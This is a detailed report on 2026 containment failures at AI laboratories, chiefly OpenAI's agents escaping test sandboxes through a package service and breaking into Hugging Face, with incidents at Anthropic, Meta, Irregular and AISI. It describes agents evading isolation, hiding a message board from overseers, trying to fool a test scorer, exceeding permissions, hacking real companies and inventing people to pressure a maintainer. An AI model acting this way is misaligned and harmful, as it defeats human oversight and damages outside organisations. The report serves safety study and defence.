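# Why safety controls fail at AI laboratories, and whether they keep pace with capability

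## What are safety controls, and what counts as a failure?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them, training and testing them on computers they control before releasing them to the public. Many of these models now work as agents, which complete tasks by taking a series of actions with software tools, such as running code, searching files and calling other programs, often with nobody watching each step. A capable agent can do harm before its release as well as after. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The same month, Anthropic said its Claude models had hacked three companies during tests (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*).

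A safety control is any technical or organisational measure that a laboratory takes to prevent, detect or limit harm from an AI system. Examples include a firewall and a rule about who may stop a training run. A safeguard is a safety control that a company attaches to a model in use. One example is a classifier, a program that screens requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Companies often use "safeguard" more broadly, to mean any safety control.

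### From training to release

A frontier model goes through training, capability evaluation, internal use and release. These stages overlap, and a laboratory may well test a model before its training is finished.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Reinforcement learning follows: the model attempts tasks, a grader rewards outcomes, and the model learns to repeat what earned reward. Reinforcement learning for agents involves letting the model act. OpenAI's 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a training and testing environment that gave agents a command line, a browser and a way to install software packages. OpenAI acknowledged in *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) that models in development may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training.

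The basic control during training is isolation, usually in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a model's actions away from other systems and the internet. Access limits determine which files, passwords and services the model can reach from inside the sandbox. Alignment training works on the model itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) defines alignment as the work of making AI systems "behave as intended and responsive to human oversight". Reward hacking works against alignment. A model obtains a reward or score in a way the designers did not intend, and further training can strengthen the habit. Laboratories also monitor their models. Chain-of-thought monitoring, the form most specific to AI, checks a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour.

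A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. Laboratories run these tests during training and before release, and they often switch the safeguards off when testing for dangerous abilities, for reasons explained in a later section.

Staff then start to use the model for their own work. Some models, called internal-only models, are never released outside the company. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that these models can still endanger outsiders. It compares the company to a biology laboratory, where a pathogen can leak, rather than to a car maker testing a prototype on its own track. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that internal models may run under weaker constraints than public ones and with wider permissions, including permission to change company code and run commands on critical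 infrastructure. At OpenAI, staff can connect a model to the internet, the office messaging system and the code repositories, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* from November 2026. Because a model with that much access is much less contained, the company relies more heavily on alignment and live monitoring at this stage.

Internal use also reveals behaviour that testing missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff trying out a model built to work unattended for very long stretches saw failures that the company's evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately, and then restored limited use.

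When the company releases a model, it adds safeguards against misuse by outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists content filters, user identity checks, tiered access and staged release. The decision to release is also a control, and companies often tie it to a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they say they will require stronger protections. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company must sufficiently reduce the risk from a model that reaches the High threshold before releasing it. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, the company also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

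Laboratories have recently also begun to borrow the safety case from older safety-critical industries. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it in much the same way for the deployment of a system. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) applies the idea earlier, to the decision to continue a training run, but concedes that full safety cases remain an aspiration.

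### Why dangerous tests run with the safeguards off

Suppose a laboratory tests whether a model can break into a company's network, and a classifier blocks every attempt. The model scores zero, but the score reflects the classifier rather than the model's ability. The laboratory still does not know what the model could do if a user bypassed the classifier, or whether the model needed one. Underestimating the model is the more serious mistake, because the laboratory uses the score to help decide how much protection the model gets. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists as a common element the intention to test in a way that does not underestimate a model's full capabilities.

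OpenAI's July tests followed this reasoning. They used ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it without the classifiers that block such work in its products, and let some agents reason for far longer than any outside customer's agents could. The agents also ran without the production system prompt, whose standing instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds, and without the automatic review of risky actions. That left the sandbox as the barrier between agents instructed to hack and the rest of the network.

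OpenAI later measured the effect of the missing controls and found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the production software and instructions. This is the company's own figure, and "can" suggests the favourable end of a range. But even a tenfold effect would mean that the containment around a test has to withstand many more attempts than the containment around a product.

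Those walls also have openings, because many tasks require software packages or web pages. OpenAI gave its agents an internal service for fetching packages, and says it balanced security against usefulness according to the threat as it then understood it.

The case for switching safeguards off applies to controls that block, because blocking spoils the measurement, but it does not obviously apply to controls that only monitor. A monitor that records what an agent does and pages an engineer does not affect the score until the engineer steps in, and by then the score is no longer the main concern. Yet Anthropic's models ran without the classifiers and without the public versions' safety monitoring, Gioino reported, and OpenAI's monitoring did not then cover every run that used tools. The computing that monitoring requires may be part of the reason. OpenAI says its expanded monitoring uses roughly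 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, called missing safeguards "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents", but did not name a particular case.

### Prevention, detection and response

Preventive controls, such as sandboxes, access limits, alignment training and blocking classifiers, aim to keep a harmful act from happening. Detection alerts someone to the act, and response then limits the damage.

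Detection at a large laboratory now works in layers, because no company can afford to have people, or even its best models, read everything. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers, from bottom to top: automated probes of the model's internal activity, a reviewing model, more thorough automated investigation, and people.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI built for response. Every research job must carry an identifier, and the software that generates the model's output checks that the job still has permission to run. When a monitoring system withdraws permission, output stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself breaks down, every job loses permission, which engineers call failing closed.

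Prevention can fail in the same incident where detection works. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training got past its sandbox by using a configuration mistake to gain limited access to the internet. A monitor detected the model contacting an outside chatbot, according to The Insider's Russian news report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reported.

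After July, OpenAI concluded that each of these functions needs several overlapping, independent controls. An earlier essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog also proposed "many largely-independent lines of defense" against misaligned models. Independence matters because one fault can defeat several controls at once, which is called a common-cause failure. If three controls each miss one attack in ten and their misses are unrelated, all three miss the same attack one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all the misses come from a single weakness, such as a password server that all three controls rely on, they miss together one time in ten, and two of the three add no protection.

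### Five kinds of failure

An agent training overnight at a hypothetical laboratory copies a private customer file to an outside server. The laboratory filters its outgoing traffic, or believes it does. This loss could happen in at least five ways.

1. The control was absent. The filter covers web traffic, but the agent sent the file by another channel, for which nobody had built a filter.
2. Somebody had switched the control off. An engineer disabled the filter on Monday for a test that needed a large download, and on Thursday it was still off.
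3. The agent defeated the control. The filter was running with the right settings, and the agent found a flaw in it that even the manufacturer did not know about.
4. The control raised an alarm that nobody understood. The engineer on duty saw a jump in outgoing traffic, took it for a backup and closed the alert.
5. Staff understood the alarm and did not act on it. The engineer worked out what the agent was doing and told the project lead, who wanted results by morning and let the run finish.

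The customer is equally badly off in every case, but the repairs have little in common. A stronger filter would have helped with the unknown flaw but not with the project lead.

Real incidents combine these kinds. In the July tests, OpenAI's production safeguards were "intentionally not enabled", while the gaps in its monitoring count as absence. Deliberately switching off a control need not be a failure. It becomes one when whatever should replace the control is inadequate, or when nobody remembers to switch the control back on.

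### From warning to action

A warning sign is an observation that, if interpreted correctly, indicates that a control is failing or a model is behaving dangerously. It may be an automated alert, an odd file a researcher finds, or a call from another company. A person or a tool has to notice the sign. Somebody then has to interpret it correctly and escalate it, which means passing it on to people with the authority to act. Those people have to decide what to do, and somebody has to carry out the decision. In the invented laboratory, the engineer who took the sign for a backup failed at interpretation, and the project lead failed at the decision.

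The chain depends partly on decision rights, meaning recognised authority to take a given decision, such as stopping a training run. An engineer who understands an alert at 3 a.m. but lacks the authority to act on it must find somebody who has it, and the agent keeps running in the meantime. After July, OpenAI committed to defining which signals require escalation and clarifying who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart.

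In August 2026, OpenAI also announced a rule for when staff are unsure whether an alarm is real. A likely breach of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Previously, when staff were unsure, they kept investigating while the run continued. The new rule still relies on people to pause the activity, and it doesn't help when monitors miss the signs of a breach.

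The words "rightly read" in the definition are hard to apply in hindsight. Once investigators know the outcome, they notice the signs that pointed to it and overlook the hundreds of similar alerts that meant nothing. A fair judgement should be based on what a competent person could have concluded from the information available at the time.

### Why a harmless outcome proves little

Whether an incident does harm depends on both the controls and chance. Suppose that only one in twenty escapes from a sandbox reaches something fragile. Then nineteen in twenty sandbox failures will look minor if judged by their results.

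Two cases from 2026 fit this pattern. In July, an agent at OpenAI substituted its own software image for a trusted one in a shared store. Any test machine that fetched the image could have run the agent's code. OpenAI found no evidence that a machine did so, but it does not credit a control with preventing it. Apparently no machine happened to fetch the image while the substitute was there. In the other case, the long-running model tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on the machine after some commands hung, but the kill command timed out. OpenAI lists this among the actions that its new safeguards missed when it replayed earlier sessions, and it rated all the misses as low in severity. That rating may fairly describe the result, but this miss counts as much as any other when judging the safeguards.

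Good behaviour in a test calls for similar caution. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently there than at work. The test can then make the model look better or worse than it is in use. In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reported a study in which models with a strong tendency to game the test heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. This is the reverse of what one would expect if the models behaved better when they recognised a test. Models that scored better in the test still tended to behave better in use, so the test had some predictive value.

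Harmless failures can also lead people to take later ones less seriously. An engineer who has seen ten agents exceed their permitted limits without consequence has some reason to dismiss the eleventh case. Safety researchers call this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept abnormal events as normal because earlier ones caused no disaster. But the eleventh agent may be far more capable than the first ten, or may happen to reach something fragile.

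## What warnings preceded the Hugging Face intrusion, and what was done about each?

For almost three months before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents had been using Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran as its internal service for fetching software packages, in ways nobody intended. Many of the agents shared one login to it. Agents left stray files in Artifactory, then messages to each other. Later they used it to reach the internet, and finally they took it over. OpenAI's staff noticed a problem, or its tools flagged one, three times before the intrusion and once after it.

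Almost everything public about these warnings comes from OpenAI, chiefly from its technical report of 26 August and a companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The main outside check is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI limited that investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts METR read date from 7 July or later. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own evidence. Outsiders have therefore checked the intrusion, but not the May sighting or OpenAI's handling of the alerts.

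The table shows where the chain from warning to action broke at each event. All times in this section are UTC.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who or what noticed | What OpenAI did | Link that broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent wrote a stray file to Artifactory | Nobody known | Nothing known | Noticing |
| 12 May | An agent left the first message for other agents | Nobody known | Nothing known | Noticing |
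| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team, at about this time | Unknown; the access continued | Apparently escalation |
| 27 June | Something scanned the research network | A monitoring tool, then responders | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop | Decision and escalation |
| 4–5 July | Artifactory failed, and responders found that agents had administrator control | A monitoring system, then responders | Took Artifactory offline and repaired it | Interpretation |
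| 6 July, 01:16 | The rebuilt Artifactory came online | – | Began routing traffic to it | – |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resumed | – | Launched new test runs | Decision |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents regained internet access | Nobody known | Nothing known | Noticing |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Nothing known | Noticing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | OpenAI, from the disclosure | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer | Interpretation |
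| 19 July, 12:03 | Agents were misusing Artifactory accounts | A monitoring tool | Began stopping the runs at 17:37 | Slow response |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files | Responders, with Hugging Face's help | Linked the two incidents and blocked new ExploitGym runs | None |

### April and May

The file of 20 April is the earliest trace that OpenAI's investigators found, and they found it only after the intrusion. An odd file in a package store would hardly have alarmed anyone, since the agent that left it had permission to use the store. OpenAI's public account in early August still began later, on 8 May, when an agent first discovered that it could write files to Artifactory. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives this chronology, compiled from OpenAI's talk on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference.

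The agent was in training, and OpenAI had unintentionally given it an impossible spreadsheet task. The task depended on files in Google Drive, which the agent could not reach without internet access. The agent tried and failed to get out through Artifactory, and left a file there. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file it could not reach, so it left a note in Artifactory asking someone to upload it. By the next day, other agents were finding notes like this, and over time they added their own. They did not need a security flaw, because the shared login already let them read and write in the same place.

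That first note is important mostly in hindsight. It meant that agents working on separate tasks now had a way to communicate, but a person who read it on 12 May might have thought it was just a curiosity. Probably nobody read it. OpenAI says its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on staff using models to write code, rather than on research workloads such as this one.

At 18:24 on 26 May, agents first reached an outside address through Artifactory. At about the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of internet access that OpenAI had disallowed. The team did not need to foresee the events of July to recognise this as a control failure, because OpenAI had cut these agents off from the internet.

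In its technical report, OpenAI did not identify the team or say whom the team told or what it did next. If the team tried to close the route, it failed. On 4 June agents were using Artifactory to reach a public relay service on the web, and by 17 June they were also exchanging messages on a second copy of Artifactory. Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI "knew" in late May that its models were exploiting a flaw to get online. That is a slightly stronger claim than OpenAI's own statement that one team observed the access. It is still unknown whether any senior person heard about it in May.

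Also that evening, agents in a separate workload used OpenAI's controlled web service to write data to Hugging Face, with login tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly. This resembles the July intrusion, but OpenAI says it has no evidence that the two were connected, and the resemblance alone doesn't show that the first was preparation for the second.

The missed warning in May may have allowed OpenAI to train a new model while agents could still get online through Artifactory. According to Willison, OpenAI began training this "highly persistent" model on 11 June, 16 days after agents first got online that way. The model could read what earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and it appears to be the internal-only model that later carried out most of the intrusion. OpenAI confirms that the model behind the intrusion trained while the message board and the unintended internet access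 both existed.

### The June alert

At 20:15 on 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used a previously unknown flaw to make themselves administrators of Artifactory. Within 22 minutes they had created two administrator accounts. The next day a security tool raised an alert about something scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

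The tool had worked, and the responders had understood most of its output. They apparently missed the new administrator accounts, which were at most a little over a day old. According to OpenAI, responders first found signs of an administrator-level compromise on 5 July.

OpenAI has not published the reasons for the advice, which looks poor even without knowing what happened in July. ExploitGym gives each agent a particular piece of software to attack, and OpenAI's own network was not among the targets. The agents were also supposed to work alone. Hacking from an ExploitGym run could look normal, because the test instructs agents to hack, but the responders had just learned enough to see that both limits had failed.

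Stopping that run might not have prevented the intrusion, because agents in other runs also used Artifactory. A stop would have helped most if it had led someone to inspect Artifactory closely, which nobody did until the service failed eight days later. In the meantime, agents installed software that let them run their own commands on Artifactory, and they used the board to share credentials and results.

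According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know that the message board existed when Artifactory broke down in July, so what the responders learned on 27 June had not reached them either. By then at least two groups at the company had seen the board, the internal team in May and the responders in June.

### Repair and resumption

Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overwhelmed Artifactory and it stopped working. A monitoring system raised an alert the next day, and responders opened a security incident at 19:50. They found an unauthorised account, unauthorised storage areas and added software that could run commands, all signs that somebody had gained administrator control. OpenAI took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt copy was running by 01:16 on 6 July. OpenAI also removed the shared login from new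 research workloads, blocked the flaw that the agents had used, restricted the requests they could make and reported the flaw to JFrog.

The response was quick, and part of it worked. Agents failed when they tried to become administrators again on 9 July, and succeeded on 13 July only by finding another flaw.

Rebuilding Artifactory also erased the message board, and accounts differ on whether anyone intended that. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), which drew on the Black Hat talk, reported that OpenAI had discovered the messages and shut the operation down in early July. Three weeks later, in its companion post, OpenAI described the loss of the board as a side effect of the repair. In Fortune's account, the company understood the problem and the agents got around its solution. OpenAI's account is that the people in charge of the repair did not know agents had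 been communicating, so they had no reason to check whether the agents would start again. OpenAI's account is probably more accurate, since it is more detailed and less flattering to the company.

One more warning sign appeared before the tests restarted. At 12:56 on 6 July, less than 12 hours after the rebuilt service came online, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. The attempts presumably came from agents. OpenAI has not said whether anyone noticed them at the time.

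Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI has not said who approved this. Over the next day or so, it launched ExploitGym experiments with tens of thousands of agents, according to METR. At 00:06 on 8 July, 46 hours and 50 minutes after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached a public bug-tracking website. These agents were working on cyber evaluations, which had been suspended until the 7th, so they took at most about 24 hours to get out. By 16:01 on 8 July, agents had a working message board again.

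(The timeline in OpenAI's companion post lists the rebuild under 8 July. The calculation here uses the technical report, which gives the time to the minute.)

*What happened OpenAI and HuggingFace*, a commentary on the forum GreaterWrong, calls it "utterly insane" that OpenAI let the models continue training after the rebuild. The language is strong, but the objection doesn't depend on hindsight. Responders had just found an administrator-level takeover of a company server, and OpenAI's own agents were responsible. The repairs dealt with how the agents got in, but not with why agents in a test were attacking the laboratory's server or whether they would look for another way in.

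The leaders who handled the incident did not know about the May sighting or the June findings, so they could reasonably have seen it as a single flaw in one product, which they had now fixed. Staff elsewhere in the company had the information that would have made it look like part of a pattern.

### The intrusion and its scale

METR found that within a few hours of the first message on what became the main message board, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. Many had ExploitGym tasks that were impossible to solve, and they were looking for ways to fool the test's automated scorer. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user logins in a public dataset and posted them to the board. The agents hoped to learn from Hugging Face's systems how the scorer worked.

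Early on 11 July, an agent extracted confidential data, including credentials, from one of Hugging Face's production servers. At 16:07 that day, another agent ran its own commands on a server. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of servers managed together).

METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Of 533 agents active on the board before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, though some may have done so only briefly. These figures are estimates. METR worked from records OpenAI supplied and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them because there was so much material.

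Hugging Face's evidence, which doesn't depend on OpenAI's records, also suggests that the intrusion was large. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's forensic timeline, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. The timeline spans about four and a half days and includes the agents' preparations on other organisations' systems.

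The damage was serious but limited. According to OpenAI, the agents did the following:

- ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the servers that process datasets
- took full control of at least one production machine
- downloaded four private code repositories
- collected credentials for databases, cloud services, the company's private network and its internal messaging system
- copied some private data, including test material that belonged to Hugging Face's users.

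The agents also changed a private code repository and proposed a change to the company's software, but it never reached the released product. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The agents also broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and launched attacks from it. They stored files in a stranger's account on a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1.

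None of OpenAI's controls is known to have stopped the attack. On 9 July, the company's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent found another route, and OpenAI does not report that the block raised an alarm. The attack was slowing on 12 July because many agents' runs had ended at about the same time, for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) concluded that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and had failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation.

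### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face caught the intrusion within days, using language models to search its security records for unusual activity. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and blamed an autonomous system of AI agents, but it did not know which model powered them. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected.

OpenAI might have suspected itself. Hugging Face had described a swarm of short-lived sandboxes that seemed to be running a tool for security research. OpenAI had been running hacking agents in sandboxes that same week, and 11 days before the disclosure it had found that such agents had taken over one of its servers. The connection is easier to see in hindsight, though, because Hugging Face's description also fitted an outside criminal using a freely available model, and OpenAI's staff believed that their sandboxes were cut off from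 the internet. The people who had seen agents online in May were best placed to doubt that belief.

OpenAI's agents remained active after the attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July. They regained administrator control of Artifactory that day, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have noticed for six days. On 19 July at 12:03 (shortly after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco), a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on accounts connected with Artifactory, but nothing in the alert linked it to Hugging Face.

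Over the next few hours, the agents went much further into OpenAI's own systems. By 14:43 they were reading 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the monitoring tool itself, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. By 15:59 the agents controlled the underlying machine, and at 16:48 one of them created another administrator account. At 17:34 an agent solved the exercise it had been given. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. Under the 30-minute rule that OpenAI announced in August, the runs could have stopped about five hours sooner, if the rule covered this kind of alert.

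Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by the agents and disabled 311 storage areas in Artifactory that the agents had used for messages. That day they also found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had kept in the Organization 1 account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. It had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own evidence. The two companies compared their findings and worked out that they were investigating the same incident, and OpenAI said so publicly the next day.

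### How long OpenAI had to act

OpenAI had blocked all new ExploitGym runs by 20 July, which is a reasonable date for containment. That was about 55 days after the internal team's observation (which OpenAI dates to "around" 26 May), 23 days after the June alert and 15 days after responders found the administrator-level compromise. Containment could also be dated to 19 July, when responders began stopping runs, or to 25 July, when OpenAI halted all training and use of the main model involved.

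For Hugging Face, the time left to act before agents ran commands on its servers matters more. OpenAI had 46 days after the May sighting, 14 after the June alert and six after the July discovery.

Months before the intrusion, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to *The New York Times* (republished by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*). Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no new protections followed. An OpenAI spokesman said the company takes safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. Unlike the alerts, the emails identified a general weakness rather than a particular event, so executives had no specific run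 to stop, but they did have a reason to check what the monitors covered.

OpenAI's first public statement, published on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026), mentioned none of the warnings from May or June. Willison's chronology of the August talk includes neither the May sighting nor the June alert. In its technical report five weeks after its first statement, OpenAI conceded that some of the early signs "could have triggered an earlier response", but it presented this as a judgement made in hindsight and did not say which signs it meant. The appeal to hindsight is fair for the stray file and the first note. It is much less convincing for the May sighting, the June alert and the July takeover, because in each of those cases people at OpenAI had seen agents break a limit the company had set.

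OpenAI also says that if its current monitoring of models' reasoning had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, and OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to catch such behaviour after studying this incident. Even if the claim is right, the page would have come well after the June alert, which reached responders 14 days before agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

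## Why did isolation fail at several organisations in the same year?

In 2026, agents under test for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, acted against real people or organisations outside their tests. These cases had fewer separate causes than the number of organisations suggests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got out of OpenAI's own research environment through a service inside it. Anthropic's and Meta's cases, and a second one involving OpenAI's models, happened in test environments that one outside firm, Irregular, had built. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they did not need to break out.

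### One testing firm, three laboratories

Irregular, a Tel Aviv company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests unreleased models for hacking ability. Its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and a funding round in September 2025 reportedly valued it at $450 million, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment*. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes running thousands of simulations on several models before a release, typically within 48 to 72 hours.

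Anthropic's cases all began with a capture-the-flag challenge, an exercise in which the model must break into a simulated machine and retrieve hidden information. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did. Neither company knew this because of a misunderstanding between them, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

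In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, so it attacked a real company of the same name and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry, and fifteen outside systems ran it in the hour or so that it was available. One of these was a security company's scanner, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 outside targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the company was real. Weak passwords and unprotected services were enough in all three cases, and none of the models needed an unknown software flaw.

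Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own evaluation runs, and by the next day it had identified all three incidents. The review missed a fourth, from January, which Anthropic disclosed in September. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. The first search had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found nothing else as severe.

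US Rep. Casar's office objected in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The January case went unnoticed for about seven months, which supports the objection.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but by September it had concluded that the models were too ready to explain away signs that the internet was real and too willing to do harm to complete the task. It still believes that a properly sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents.

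Meta's case became public in August. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (The Star, 2026) reports that one of Meta's models gained internet access during a test and exploited a flaw in another company's service, and that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites unnamed sources who said the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and had changed the company's internal systems. OpenAI learned from Irregular on 29 July that its models were involved too. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage from OpenAI's post about a model that attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of its fictional target.

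Irregular traces all these disclosures to a single evaluation scenario. Its engineers had invented a company name, checked it against existing companies and websites, and missed a little-known real domain. That explains why models from different laboratories attacked the same website. It can't explain every incident, because Anthropic says that each of its three July incidents used a different fictional scenario. The common factor in the incidents was the open internet connection.

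Irregular adds that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. This rate reflects the models' behaviour more than the security of the environment. Isolation had already failed in every run where the connection was open, including those where the model never used the connection against anyone.

Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models offline during tests was a matter of "basic control measures" (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026). An unnamed person familiar with the matter told Semafor that Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests.

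A laboratory benefits from hiring an outside tester because the tester's scenarios and judgement do not come from the laboratory's own staff. But if three laboratories hire the same tester, its mistakes affect all three. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the pattern as a problem in the evaluation supply chain. That explanation fits these cases but does not cover OpenAI's own environment or AISI's.

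### AISI's open connection

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models, done to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. AISI ran the models with their developers' classifiers off, and with internet access because a human attacker would have it too. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

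In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

The sandbox kept the agents out of AISI's own systems. But AISI had no limits on what the agents could do online and no monitor built to watch the test as it ran. Its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

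| Case | What was meant to be isolated | What failed | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own tests, July | Test sandboxes, from the internet | A shared package service became an indirect route out | Hugging Face noticed the intrusion; OpenAI's tools later flagged related activity |
| Anthropic, three incidents disclosed in July | Irregular's simulated networks, from the internet | The internet connection was open | Anthropic, in a review that OpenAI's disclosure prompted |
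| Anthropic, January incident disclosed in September | A simulated network from the same firm | The internet connection was open | Anthropic, while gathering transcripts for METR |
| Meta, disclosed in August | An Irregular test environment, from the internet | The internet connection was open | Unclear |
| OpenAI's models at Irregular, disclosed in August | An Irregular test environment, from the internet | The internet connection was open, and a fictional target shared a real domain name | Irregular told OpenAI |
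| AISI, July | AISI's other systems; internet access was deliberate | Isolation held, but AISI had no live monitoring of the test and few limits on internet use | AISI's general security monitoring |

### How the walls came to have holes

A sandbox with no direct connection to the internet may still have an indirect one. OpenAI designed its test environment so that Artifactory, rather than the agents' containers, contacted public software sites. Artifactory needed an outside connection to do this, and once agents could make it fetch things of their choosing, they could use that connection too. Any service that agents can reach, and that can itself reach the outside, is therefore part of the isolation boundary and must be defended as carefully as the sandbox.

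The shared login made this worse. If each run has its own login with access only to its own files, an agent that misuses the service affects only that run, and the agent's name appears in the logs. The June takeover of Artifactory began with OpenAI's shared login and gave the agents control of a service that many other workloads relied on.

Misconfigurations are harder to notice than break-ins because nothing stops working. A test meant to run offline also runs normally online, and its score doesn't show that the connection was open. Such mistakes seem to be common. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company checked its recent internal evaluations in August and found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had made use of, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

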